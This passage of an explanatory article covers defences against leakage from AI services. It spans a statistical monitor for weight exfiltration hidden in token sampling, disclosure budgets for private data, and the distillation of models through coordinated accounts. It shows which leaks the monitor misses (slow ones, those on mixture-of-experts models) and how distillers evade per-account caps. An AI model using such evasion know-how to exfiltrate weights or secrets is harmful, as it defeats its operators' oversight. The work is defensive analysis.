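Checking only whether an answer contained a mismatch would have been nearly useless, because 41% to 87% of honest answers contained at least one. The monitor instead uses how much higher the trusted server scored a different token. Honest servers differed from the trusted server 10% to 40% of the time when two tokens scored almost equally, but less than 0.1% of the time when one scored clearly higher. The monitor tracks evidence separately for seven events, each requiring a different gap in score. It raises an alarm when the average of that evidence reaches 200, so nobody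 has to guess which event a thief will cause.

The researchers then collected 250 new honest answers and 250 answers for each simulated leak. They made 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each case by drawing from these at random, with repeats allowed.

In the first leak, the thief could not see the random numbers used to choose tokens. The new method raised an alarm in every leaking stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and in none of the honest ones. An alarm set to go off at the first dangerous token missed every leaking stream and went off in every honest one, because the leak produced none of the low-ranked tokens classed as dangerous, while noise in the honest streams occasionally did. Rinberg and colleagues had not recommended using their classes this way, so the result is evidence against alarms on single events more than against their work.

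In the second leak, the thief could see the random numbers and imitate honest noise more closely. The researchers tried three leak speeds for each model, measured in bits of stolen data per token. The table shows the share of leaking streams that the new method detected within 250 answers.

| Model | Slowest leak | Middle speed | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
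| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The method still raised no false alarms, but it missed nearly all of the slowest leaks and almost all leaks on the last two models. Honest answers from those two had three to four times the mismatch rate of the other two, which made it easier for a thief to hide a leak. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, but four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

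The single-event rule raised an alarm in 63% to 100% of these leaking streams, but it also did so in at least 98% of honest ones, so an alarm was not useful evidence of a leak.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than 1,000 streams might suggest, because all the honest streams for a model reuse the same 250 answers. The guarantee depends on the proof. The tests also ran one request at a time, which leaves out the changes in load that cause most of the noise on a busy service. A real provider might need a higher q and miss more leaks.

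### Late leaks and large fleets

The monitor estimates r from all the answers it has checked, so a long period without a leak delays detection when one starts. Suppose q is 5%, a server produces events in 4% of its first 10,000 checked answers, and a leak then raises the rate to 20%. The overall share passes 5% only after about 670 more answers, and λ stays at zero until then. If the leak had been there from the start, about 38 answers could have been enough to detect it.

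Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm causes some delay of this kind. According to *E-detectors* (2022), the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the leak begins, much more slowly than in this example. A company could also restart the evidence every week, but each restart adds another 0.5% chance that noise alone will bring the evidence to 200. After 52 restarts with the same q, the limit on the chance of a false alarm would be 26.5%, including the allowance for a wrong q.

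The company also has to choose whether to monitor its servers separately or together. If it monitors 1,000 servers separately, each with a 1% limit on false alarms, it could expect up to ten false alarms. To compensate, it can raise the alarm level for each server from 200 to 200,000. Detection then takes only about 2.3 times as many answers, because the evidence grows by multiplication. Separate monitoring works well if the thief controls one server, but combining all the answers into one stream finds the leak sooner if the thief takes a little from every server.

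### How the cap and the alarm work together

The upload cap limits how much a thief can take per day, and the accumulated evidence limits for how many days:

total leaked ≤ daily upload cap × share the thief can use × days until the company stops the leak

If a company caps uploads at 1 TB a day and a thief can use 0.5% of that, the thief gets at most 5 GB a day and needs at least 200 days to take 1 TB of weights. If the company stops the leak after ten days, the thief has at most 50 GB, or 5% of the weights. Halving the cap or stopping the leak in half the time would halve this amount.

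The leaks that the experiment missed are less alarming for weights than they may seem, because a large service sends 250 answers in a fraction of a second. Suppose the service produces 1 TB of text a day, or about 250 billion tokens at roughly four bytes each. The fastest leak that escaped detection entirely carried 0.030 bits per token. At that rate, taking 1 TB of weights would require about 1,050 days, even if every answer carried stolen data. The company could check millions of answers in that time. An event rate one percentage point above q would show up after several thousand answers, so only a leak that kept its rate at or below q could continue undetected. Collecting more honest answers for calibration lowers q, which limits such a leak further.

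An alarm shows that the answers have changed, but not why. The check could also catch a fault like the one Karvonen and colleagues mention at Anthropic, which went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Rinberg and colleagues therefore suggest measured responses, such as slowing the affected users or machines, isolating servers that keep producing suspicious answers, and having people review the case.

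A company could also tighten the upload cap before the evidence reaches 200, for example by halving a server's cap when the evidence reaches 20. An honest server has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, apart from the allowance for a wrong q. The lower cap would slow a possible thief while the monitor gathered more evidence, and a mistake would only slow some customers' answers.

### Small secrets can still escape

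Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that a leak too slow for stealing weights can still carry small secrets. An encryption key is often 256 bits long. The leak at 0.030 bits per token carries 8.5 bits in an average answer of about 280 tokens, so about 30 answers would be enough to leak the key. The monitor caught the first kind of leak on the same model after a median of 14 answers, but even that leak could have carried up to about 470 bits by then.

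An attacker may need to steal only a decryption key. Rinberg and colleagues describe a case in which the attacker has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights. Neither an upload cap nor accumulated evidence can reliably prevent the theft of a key, so the company has to keep such keys off the servers that handle customer requests.

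## Disclosure budgets: limiting what many small answers reveal

A typical password is even smaller than an encryption key, and whether someone has a particular illness is a single bit, so an upload cap can't protect either. A disclosure budget instead counts how much the answers reveal about the secret. This is harder to measure than bytes, because an answer can reveal something about a person without mentioning them.

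### Two harmless questions about one person

Suppose a company's HR agent answers questions about health insurance claims, but only for groups of at least 100 people. Someone asks how many of the 1,200 employees claimed for cancer treatment last year, and the agent answers 31. The same person then asks how many employees outside the Lisbon office did, and the agent answers 30. Both groups are much larger than 100, but only one employee works in Lisbon, so the two answers together reveal that this employee claimed for cancer treatment.

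The agent could refuse any question whose group differs by one person from the group in an earlier question, but an attacker can get the same information from a longer series of questions. The agent could also add a random error to each answer. Dinur and Nissim worked out how large these errors need to be in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003). They modelled a database as one yes or no per person, and each question as a count of the yeses in a chosen group. An attacker asks about many random groups, then looks for a list of yeses and noes that fits all the answers, allowing for the errors.

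If the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of people, any list that fits the answers must be right about almost everyone. For 10,000 people the square root is 100, so errors of five or ten would be too small to rely on for privacy. The number of questions needed grows only a little faster than the number of people, and a computer can find the list efficiently. The article *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* credits this discovery with leading directly to differential privacy, now the standard way to measure privacy loss.

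### What ε measures

Differential privacy compares two databases, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A way of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible answer,

probability of the answer from D ≤ e^ε × probability of the same answer from D′

A small ε means the answers would be almost equally likely whatever that person's record contained, so they reveal little about the person. The table shows the worst case for someone who initially puts the chance that the Lisbon employee had cancer treatment at 1%.

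| Total ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest estimate after the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55 times | 36% |
| 6.3 | 550 times | 85% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 99.6% |

For counts, the agent can meet the definition by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, each answer is off by 10 on average. The agent might then answer 38 and 24 instead of 31 and 30, and a reader could infer little about Lisbon from the difference. This much noise would leave a count of 31 with little use, though a count of 600 would still be useful.

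Noise protects less with each new answer. If the agent adds fresh noise every time, an attacker can ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the typical error from 10 to about 1. The agent can prevent this by storing and repeating its first answer, which reveals nothing new. But an attacker can also combine answers about overlapping groups, so the agent has to count every new answer against a budget. The losses add up because two answers at ε = 0.1 can each multiply the odds by e^0.1, and together by e^0.2.

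### A hundred questions at ε = 0.1

By simple addition, 100 questions at ε = 0.1 cost 100 × 0.1 = 10. This assumes that every answer pushes the attacker towards the truth as strongly as possible. In practice, the noise makes some answers point the wrong way, and these partly cancel the others. The advanced composition bound takes this into account. For k questions,

total ε = ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

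where δ is the chance that the loss is greater than this total. If δ is one in a million, then ln(1/δ) is about 13.8, and

total ε = 0.1 × √(200 × 13.8) + 100 × 0.1 × 0.105 ≈ 5.26 + 1.05 ≈ 6.3

The more careful calculation gives a lower total for the same questions and noise. With a budget of 10, the company could allow 216 questions instead of 100, if it accepts the one-in-a-million chance of a greater loss.

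The formula doesn't always give a lower total than simple addition. At ε = 0.1, simple addition gives the lower total for up to 34 questions. If each answer has an ε above about 0.69, simple addition always does, because e^ε − 1 is then greater than 1.

When the budget runs out, the agent must stop answering new questions about those records, including legitimate ones. The company can make the budget last longer by adding more noise to each answer. If the ε values are simply added, a total budget of ε = 1 covers 100 questions at ε = 0.01 each, but each count is then off by 100 on average.

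### Apple's daily allowance

A company that wants fresh statistics every day can't use a budget that runs out permanently. Apple faced this problem in 2016, when it began using differential privacy to learn which words and emoji people typed. Its devices add noise to the data before sending it, so Apple never receives the true values.

Apple did not publish its ε at first. Tang, Korolova and colleagues found it by analysing the code, changing settings and watching what the computer prepared to send (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017).

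| Feature | ε per item | New items allowed per day | Loss allowed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The links feature did not seem to work on Macs yet, so the actual maximum there was 6 a day. The loss for each item was within the range researchers normally use. But the allowance refilled every day, like the loss budget for purchasing agents, and nothing limited the total. After a year, the permitted loss reaches 2,190 at 6 a day and 5,840 at 16 a day, totals so high that they guarantee practically nothing.

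Unused allowance also carried over, as in a token bucket with no maximum capacity. Someone who typed no emoji for 20 days built up a balance of 20. If they then typed two emoji in each of ten languages, the computer would include ten in the next report and the other ten in the one after.

Apple could change the limits without telling users. Between two minor versions of macOS, it doubled the number of new words a computer could report each day. In a test version of iOS 11, Tang and colleagues found that the permitted daily privacy loss had risen by at least 29.

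These totals describe the worst case, in which someone can link all of one person's reports. According to Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, an undated document that covers iOS 11, the reports carry no identifier, Apple doesn't store internet addresses, and it keeps the data for at most 18 months. If nobody can link the reports, each one reveals only its own small amount. But users then have to trust Apple not to link them, and adding noise on the device was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. In 2022, researchers at Imperial College London showed that an attacker with repeated noisy reports from one user can sort the possible items into groups and infer which group the user prefers.

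The overview also lists Apple's published limits, which allow an ε of 4 for each emoji report, compared with the 1 found on macOS Sierra. If the limit of two reports a day applies separately to word suggestions and lookup hints, the published limits add up to a total ε of 38 a day. The digital rights group Access Now pointed out that Apple's paper did not refute the finding that total privacy loss has no limit in the long run.

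Apple has since added another method. MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025) reports that Apple creates artificial data that resembles overall trends in what people write, and has devices compare it with real data. Apple includes only users who have agreed to share device analytics. In a passage quoted by MacStories, Apple describes asking randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a particular fragment of text. Some replies are random, and Apple sets the share of random replies so that hundreds of people must use a term before it can appear in the results. This protects unusual phrases, but it doesn't limit what one device reveals over its lifetime.

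### A ledger for answers about private documents

AI agents reveal information in free text, and it is harder to set how much of a disclosure budget a text answer uses than how much a count uses. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies a small model on a user's device that reads private documents and gets help from a larger model in the cloud. The cloud model receives only the question, or a version of the document that the user has approved for sharing.

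In one common arrangement, a small model drafts a few tokens at a time and a cloud model accepts or rejects them. Researchers hid a six-digit code in documents and asked for it in 48 sessions. The code never appeared in an answer, but in five sessions all six digits reached the cloud in rejected drafts, which a budget that counted only answers would have missed.

Their own system sends the cloud nothing but the answer so far:

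1. The cloud model proposes the next few tokens and gives the probabilities of the likeliest choices at each position.
2. The device adjusts these probabilities using the private document and picks each token itself.
3. A ledger on the device charges for how far the document shifted the probabilities.
4. When the device picks a different token from the cloud's, or reaches the end of the proposal, it sends the answer so far and the cloud continues from there.
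5. Once the budget for the answer runs out, the device stops using the document and follows the cloud's probabilities.

The charge for a token is the sum, over all possible tokens, of

new probability × ln(new probability ÷ cloud's probability)

The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If the cloud gives "yes" and "no" a 50% probability each and the document shifts this to 90% and 10%, the charge is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. When the cloud gives all ten digits equal probability, the charge for choosing one is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, so the charge for a random six-digit code is about 13.8 nats.

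A budget of 4 nats is less than a third of what revealing the whole code would use, but it still allows up to a 34% chance that the cloud guesses the code. The budget limits an average over the tokens the device might pick, so a system could stay within 4 nats by revealing the whole code about a third of the time and almost nothing otherwise. To keep the chance below one in a thousand, the budget has to be about 0.006 nats, so the code can barely affect the answer. In the tests, 46 of 48 answers contained the code when there was no limit, and none did with a budget of 4 or 16 nats. The 16-nat budget guarantees nothing, though, because revealing the whole code uses less than that.

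The researchers also tested 300 school mathematics problems, with the numbers hidden from the cloud. The table gives results for the smaller of two local models.

| Method | Correct answers | Average charge in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud model without the numbers | 2% | None |
| Small model alone | 41% | None |
| Both models, budget of 16 nats | 2% | 16 |
| Both models, budget of 64 nats | 53% | 59 |
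| Both models, no limit | 83% | 72 |
| Cloud writes a program, device runs it on the real numbers | 69% | None |
| Cloud model with the full problem | 92% | Not charged |

With a budget of 16 nats, the two models together did far worse than the small model alone, because the budget ran out before they finished the problem. The program did better than the two models did with 64 nats, and it revealed nothing about the numbers, so for calculations like these it is better to redesign the task than to ration disclosure. Questions about documents often needed less disclosure, and with no limit the median answer used 10 nats.

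Charges also add up across answers. Ten answers with a budget of 4 nats each allow 40 nats in total, enough to reveal the six-digit code. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping one ledger per document.

### A budget for each file

*PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that work on private files while a cloud model plans the steps. The cloud model never sees the files. It receives a short description of each, such as "code file, authentication module, restricted", and sends the local system requests to carry out operations on them.

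Someone who combines these descriptions can still identify a file. In one test, an attacker had to match a description to one of 15 known files. Guessing at random succeeded 6.6% of the time. Knowing the file's type raised this to 33.5%, adding its role raised it to 78.6%, and the full description raised it to 94.1%.

PlanTwin therefore gives each file a disclosure budget. Revealing its type uses 0.5 points, its role 2, each label for its contents 1 and each link to another file 3. A description with a type, role, two content labels and one link uses 0.5 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 7.5 points. Sending the same details again uses no more points. The researchers chose these point values by judging how identifying each detail is, and they don't claim that the budget gives a full mathematical guarantee. The matching test ran without the budget, so it shows why a limit is needed but not how well this one works.

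The researchers ran 58 tasks in a row without resetting the budget to see how it is used up. They scored each plan by how well its operations matched the expected ones, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Type of task | Fresh budget for each task | One budget across all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.773 | 0.767 |
| Coding | 0.753 | 0.520 |
| Data pipelines | 1.000 | 0.833 |

The overall score hardly changed, so an operator who checked only that score would miss the drop of almost a third in coding quality. Coding tasks kept returning to the same files, so the budgets for those files ran out and the system withheld details the planner needed. It excluded eight files or other objects entirely. Scores for document review and security incidents rose by 0.133 and 0.185, which Yu and colleagues attribute to useful context left over from earlier tasks. Each of the ten task types was scored on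 only about six tasks, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

### A learned score for leaked passwords

An attacker can get an agent to reveal a password one character at a time, perhaps in disguised form, and budgets that count tokens or file details don't cover this. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) describes NIMBUS, a monitor that uses a trained model to estimate how much each reply reveals. The model compares how well the reply fits the real secret with how well it fits 16 decoys. NIMBUS adds up these estimates over the conversation, removes suspicious parts of a reply when the total reaches 90% of the budget, and blocks the reply at 100%.

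With a budget of 10 bits, NIMBUS detected 90% of 50 artificial conversations, each with 20 turns and four to eight attempts to extract part of a secret. It blocked no legitimate replies. A safety classifier that judged each turn separately caught 12%, and a search for the secret's exact text caught none.

The researchers say that the score is not a guarantee. It tends to underestimate leakage, so more than 10 bits may have leaked when the total is 10. The comparison with 16 decoys also limits the score for one reply to log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits, so it takes at least three replies to use up the budget, even if the first contains the whole password. In the conversations that NIMBUS missed, the attacks came early and the conversation ended before the score reached the limit. An attacker can also reset the budget by starting a new conversation, unless the operator keeps the score across sessions.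 NIMBUS doesn't examine the inputs that agents send to tools, although these often include passwords.

### When most leaks come early

A running disclosure budget for a conversation is useful only if later turns matter. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, tested this with groups of agents that shared private information while doing ordinary work. They followed 970 runs of up to 20 turns and recorded when a protected value first appeared in the agents' messages, logs or other written output.

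| Turns | First disclosures | Average per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 to 3 | 188 | 94 |
| 4 to 5 | 16 | 8 |
| 6 to 10 | 19 | 4 |
| 11 to 20 | 69 | 7 |

Two thirds of the 311 first disclosures came within three turns, so a budget that blocked everything after turn 3 could have prevented at most 104 of them. It would also have stopped the agents' work. A check that caught only half of the disclosures in the first three turns would have prevented about as many and let the work continue.

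The researchers also looked for values that someone could piece together from messages that did not reveal them. They examined about 3,000 single messages or records, 3,200 pairs of channels and 173,000 pairs of agents, and confirmed no such case. This is evidence that ordinary conversation between agents does not gradually give secrets away.

It provides less evidence about deliberate extraction. The researchers scripted the turns, and about 85% of first disclosures across all channels came in response to requests for an agent to confirm a detail, so the timing depends heavily on when those requests came. Nobody chose questions so that their answers would fit together, as Dinur and Nissim's attacker does, and the tests combined at most two sources at a time.

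The choice of control therefore depends on how much one answer can reveal. If an agent might reveal a whole password or diagnosis at once, checking every answer from the first turn does more than keeping a running total. Ogundoyin and Ikram tested a filter that checks which agent is about to receive a value and disguises or removes the value if that agent has no right to it. The filter reduced the share of unauthorised disclosures that got through from 96.7% to 29% and preserved 94% of authorised ones. Removing every sensitive value reduced leaks about as much but preserved only 20.5% of authorised disclosures. Nearly all the remaining leaks were values the filter had failed to recognise.

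A running total is more useful when each answer reveals too little for a check on single answers to detect, as with health statistics or a password leaked one character at a time. It can also stop an early leak if the system counts each answer toward the total before sending it and one answer can use up the whole budget. Yuan and colleagues' ledger meets both conditions, so a budget of 4 nats restricts even the first answer. NIMBUS can't stop an early leak, because its highest score for a single reply is less than half of its budget.

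## Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Answers can give away more than the contents of a database or a document. Each answer from an AI model also shows how the model handles a task, and a competitor who collects enough answers can train another model to imitate it. Developers call this distillation. It takes three steps:

1. The developer picks a skill, such as programming, and prepares many prompts that call for it.
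2. A strong model, the teacher, answers the prompts, and the developer stores the answers.
3. The developer trains a weaker model, the student, adjusting its weights so that it becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the developer then trains the student to earn better grades.

AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a prompt it saw, which asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business customer might write that, and it looked suspicious only because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

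The answers are ordinary too. LawAI, a research institute for AI law, points out in a commentary that mass distillers receive the kind of output a legitimate user could get, and that what is unusual is their use of coordinated accounts. A filter that checks one request or one answer at a time can therefore find little sign of distillation. An upload cap also lets the answers through, since 10 billion tokens of them take up only about 40 GB.

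### 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. Spread over 100 days, it comes to fewer than seven a day, which an ordinary user could easily reach. If Anthropic had capped every account at 1,000 exchanges for life, the 24,000 accounts could still have made 24 million exchanges. The cap would not have blocked any requests if use had been even across accounts.

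Use was not even, however. The table shows how many accounts each company would have needed under the cap.

| Company | Exchanges | Main skills targeted | Accounts needed at 1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers | 150 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision | 3,400 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | 13,000 |

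Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so each made at least 3,400 exchanges on average. The cap would have limited those accounts to fewer than a million exchanges and stopped at least 70% of Moonshot's campaign, until Moonshot got more accounts. Under the cap, all three campaigns together would have needed about 16,550 accounts, fewer than the 24,000 already in use. The resellers also mixed distillation with other customers' requests, so some accounts were probably busier than these averages suggest. Those accounts would have reached the cap sooner, but this would have limited the campaigns only until the resellers opened more accounts.

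The same cap would have cut off many honest customers. A shop whose chatbot answers 1,000 questions a day would use up its lifetime allowance on the first day. A programmer whose coding agent makes 50 calls to the model per task would reach the limit after 20 tasks. Lowering the cap to 100 would force the distillers to find about 160,000 accounts, but a customer who asks five questions a day would then reach the limit in 20 days.

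Even a strict cap might not protect every skill, because a developer can improve a model with far fewer answers. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). With a cap of 1,000 answers per account, five accounts could supply 5,000.

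### How much distillation explains

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models, along with the three companies that Anthropic had already accused. The NSA, CISA and FBI write in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

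According to the agencies, DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but their list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until September 2025. The agencies also write that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they present this as an inference and give no direct evidence of state direction.

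In a November 2026 investigation carried by AsiaOne, Reuters drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. Some of this happened openly, as when Alibaba researchers described in a 2025 paper how they used OpenAI's models to generate training material in other languages. Government documents encourage distillation in general but don't call for companies to distill American models.

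American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is indeed standard, and it is not illegal. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using the models' answers to build competing models, and using fraudulent accounts is a separate issue from distillation itself.

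People close to the dispute also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The number of exchanges shows only how much the companies collected. To measure how much their models improved as a result, someone would have to train the same model with and without the collected answers. Distillation also can't reproduce everything the teacher model can do, and the student model's developer still needs advanced chips.

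### Making accounts more expensive

A cap per account limits the total only if new accounts are hard to get. For someone copying a model, a new account does what a new session does for a caller of AWS's gateway. The cap therefore works as a price:

added cost per exchange = cost of an account ÷ exchanges allowed per account

If a fraudulent account costs $10 and allows 1,000 exchanges, the cap adds one cent to the cost of each exchange, or $160,000 for 16 million. Identity checks that raised the price of an account to $100 would increase this to $1.6 million. Lowering the cap to 100 exchanges would raise the distillers' costs by the same amount, but it would block far more honest customers. Neither change would have mattered much to DeepSeek, whose 150,000 exchanges would have cost an extra $15,000 at ten cents each. The company has put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million.

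AI companies already make it difficult to open accounts from China. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, lists location blocks, phone verification, credit card requirements and live biometric checks, in which users prove their identity on camera. Gray-market sellers still supply accounts, which they register or acquire in bulk, and provide foreign phone numbers and ways to pay.

Anthropic has strengthened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types of account that fraudsters exploited most often. Stricter checks burden the honest users of these programs, which exist to give them easier access. If a check takes five minutes, a million honest applicants spend about 83,000 hours on it. Some people don't have the right documents or don't want to give a company a scan of their face. The checks also create demand for other people's identities. The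 newsletter ChinaTalk reports that the resale business feeds criminal markets that exploit ordinary people, many of them already disadvantaged.

### Linking accounts and counting them together

The alternative is to widen the scope of the cap, so that it counts a group of accounts as one party. The provider looks for details that separate customers would rarely share:

- **Payment:** DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods.
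- **Network:** Requests from many accounts come from the same internet addresses or pass through the same reseller.
- **Behavior:** Accounts send nearly identical prompts, work in a coordinated rhythm or run day and night without a break.

If accounts A and B use the same card, and B and C send the same prompts at the same times, the provider can group all three and add up their exchanges. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) lists further signs from the agencies' advisory, such as a new account that goes straight to its maximum usage, whereas honest customers usually build up more slowly. Any one of these signs could have an innocent explanation, so a provider should look for several together.

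If Anthropic had linked all 24,000 accounts to the three campaigns and capped each campaign at 100,000 exchanges, the campaigns would have ended after 300,000 exchanges, less than 2% of the actual total. If it had missed a tenth of the accounts, those 2,400 could still have made 2.4 million exchanges under an individual cap of 1,000, eight times as many as all the linked accounts combined.

Research on other kinds of misuse supports the wider count. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues reported in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (May 2026) that monitoring across accounts catches misuse that monitoring single accounts misses, although the advantage shrinks as honest traffic grows.

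Distillers adapt to linking as well. According to Paganini, StepFun automatically spread its requests over pools of accounts to get around rate limits. Anthropic found that resellers replaced each banned account with a new one, so banning accounts one by one achieves little. Moonshot mixed several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise. However, when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A simultaneous switch by thousands of accounts can help reveal that they are linked, but honest customers also rush to try a new model.

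A distiller can also divide its requests among several providers so that each sees only a small share. The NSA, CISA and the FBI therefore advise model companies, cloud platforms and resellers to compare activity across their services, much as a card network can count payments across shops. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. But as SecureWorld points out, AI companies have no established system for sharing on the scale the agencies want, and the agencies don't specify who would organise the sharing or what legal protection participants would have.

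### Making each answer less useful

A provider can also reduce how much another model can learn from each exchange, without limiting the number of exchanges. A model's written reasoning is especially valuable for training because it shows how to reach an answer, and DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent.

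If each account yields a tenth as much, a distiller needs 240,000 accounts instead of 24,000 to collect the same amount, and if each yields a hundredth as much, it needs 2.4 million. But in a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic says the fall was in reasoning tokens. Ordinary answers and finished code can still train a student model. Anthropic also can't measure what it loses to distillers it hasn't recognised.

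Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that these defenses wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, but that customers may have to pay for a legitimate request that the system blocks. If such blocks fell at random, a job in which an agent makes 200 requests could still have up to an 18% chance of at least one interruption.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. According to SecureWorld, this can mean giving less detailed reasoning or a different but still correct route to the answer, without telling the customer. A distiller who knew about the change could switch to another account. But for an honest customer flagged by mistake, a secretly altered answer may be worse than a refusal, because the customer can't appeal a mistake they don't know about. The provider won't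 hear complaints either, so it loses one way of measuring its error rate.

### Who else the wider count catches

If 3,000 students share one university connection and each makes 40 exchanges a month, their total is 120,000, above the cap of 100,000 in the earlier example. A provider that linked accounts by internet address alone would block them all. Requiring a second link, such as a shared payment card or nearly identical prompts, would prevent most of these mistakes, but a distiller could then evade the cap by using separate cards and varying its prompts.

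Companies are harder to separate from distillers because their accounts do belong together. Staff share payment details and a network, and their software sends similar prompts all day. Paganini warns that firms with many developers could set off false alarms. A large company may also need millions of exchanges, so a group cap that suits most customers would be far too low for it. The provider could set a higher cap for companies it has verified, but a distiller would then gain more by posing as one or buying access through one.

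Resellers present a similar problem. A legitimate reseller may send thousands of customers' requests through a few accounts and remove the details that distinguish one customer from another. If one customer is distilling the model, the provider has to accept the traffic or cut off the reseller's other customers too. The provider could require the reseller to attach a separate code to each customer's requests and cap each code, but a dishonest reseller could invent as many codes as it liked.

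An unconfirmed complaint shows how a false accusation of distillation could arise. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an anonymous post from 24 November 2026 on the technology forum Hacker News. The poster wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. According to the post, the company trains no models but runs automated test questions whenever it changes its AI settings. Like distillation traffic, such tests are repetitive and arrive in bursts. The poster didn't publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented two days later. If the account is accurate, the company had very little time to prove that it had not trained a model.

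Linking accounts also reduces customers' privacy. The provider has to keep customers' payment details, network addresses and patterns of use long enough to compare them, including for customers who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic used the technical data attached to requests to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and it matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The same methods could identify a journalist or a patient who had opened an account under another name.

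A provider can reduce this exposure by replacing each identifier with a code calculated from it. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) presents a tool that uses such codes to connect a user's activity over time and help customers find abusive accounts. Staff can see that two events involve the same user without seeing the user's name or email address. But the activity remains linked, and a long enough history can reveal who the user is even without a name.
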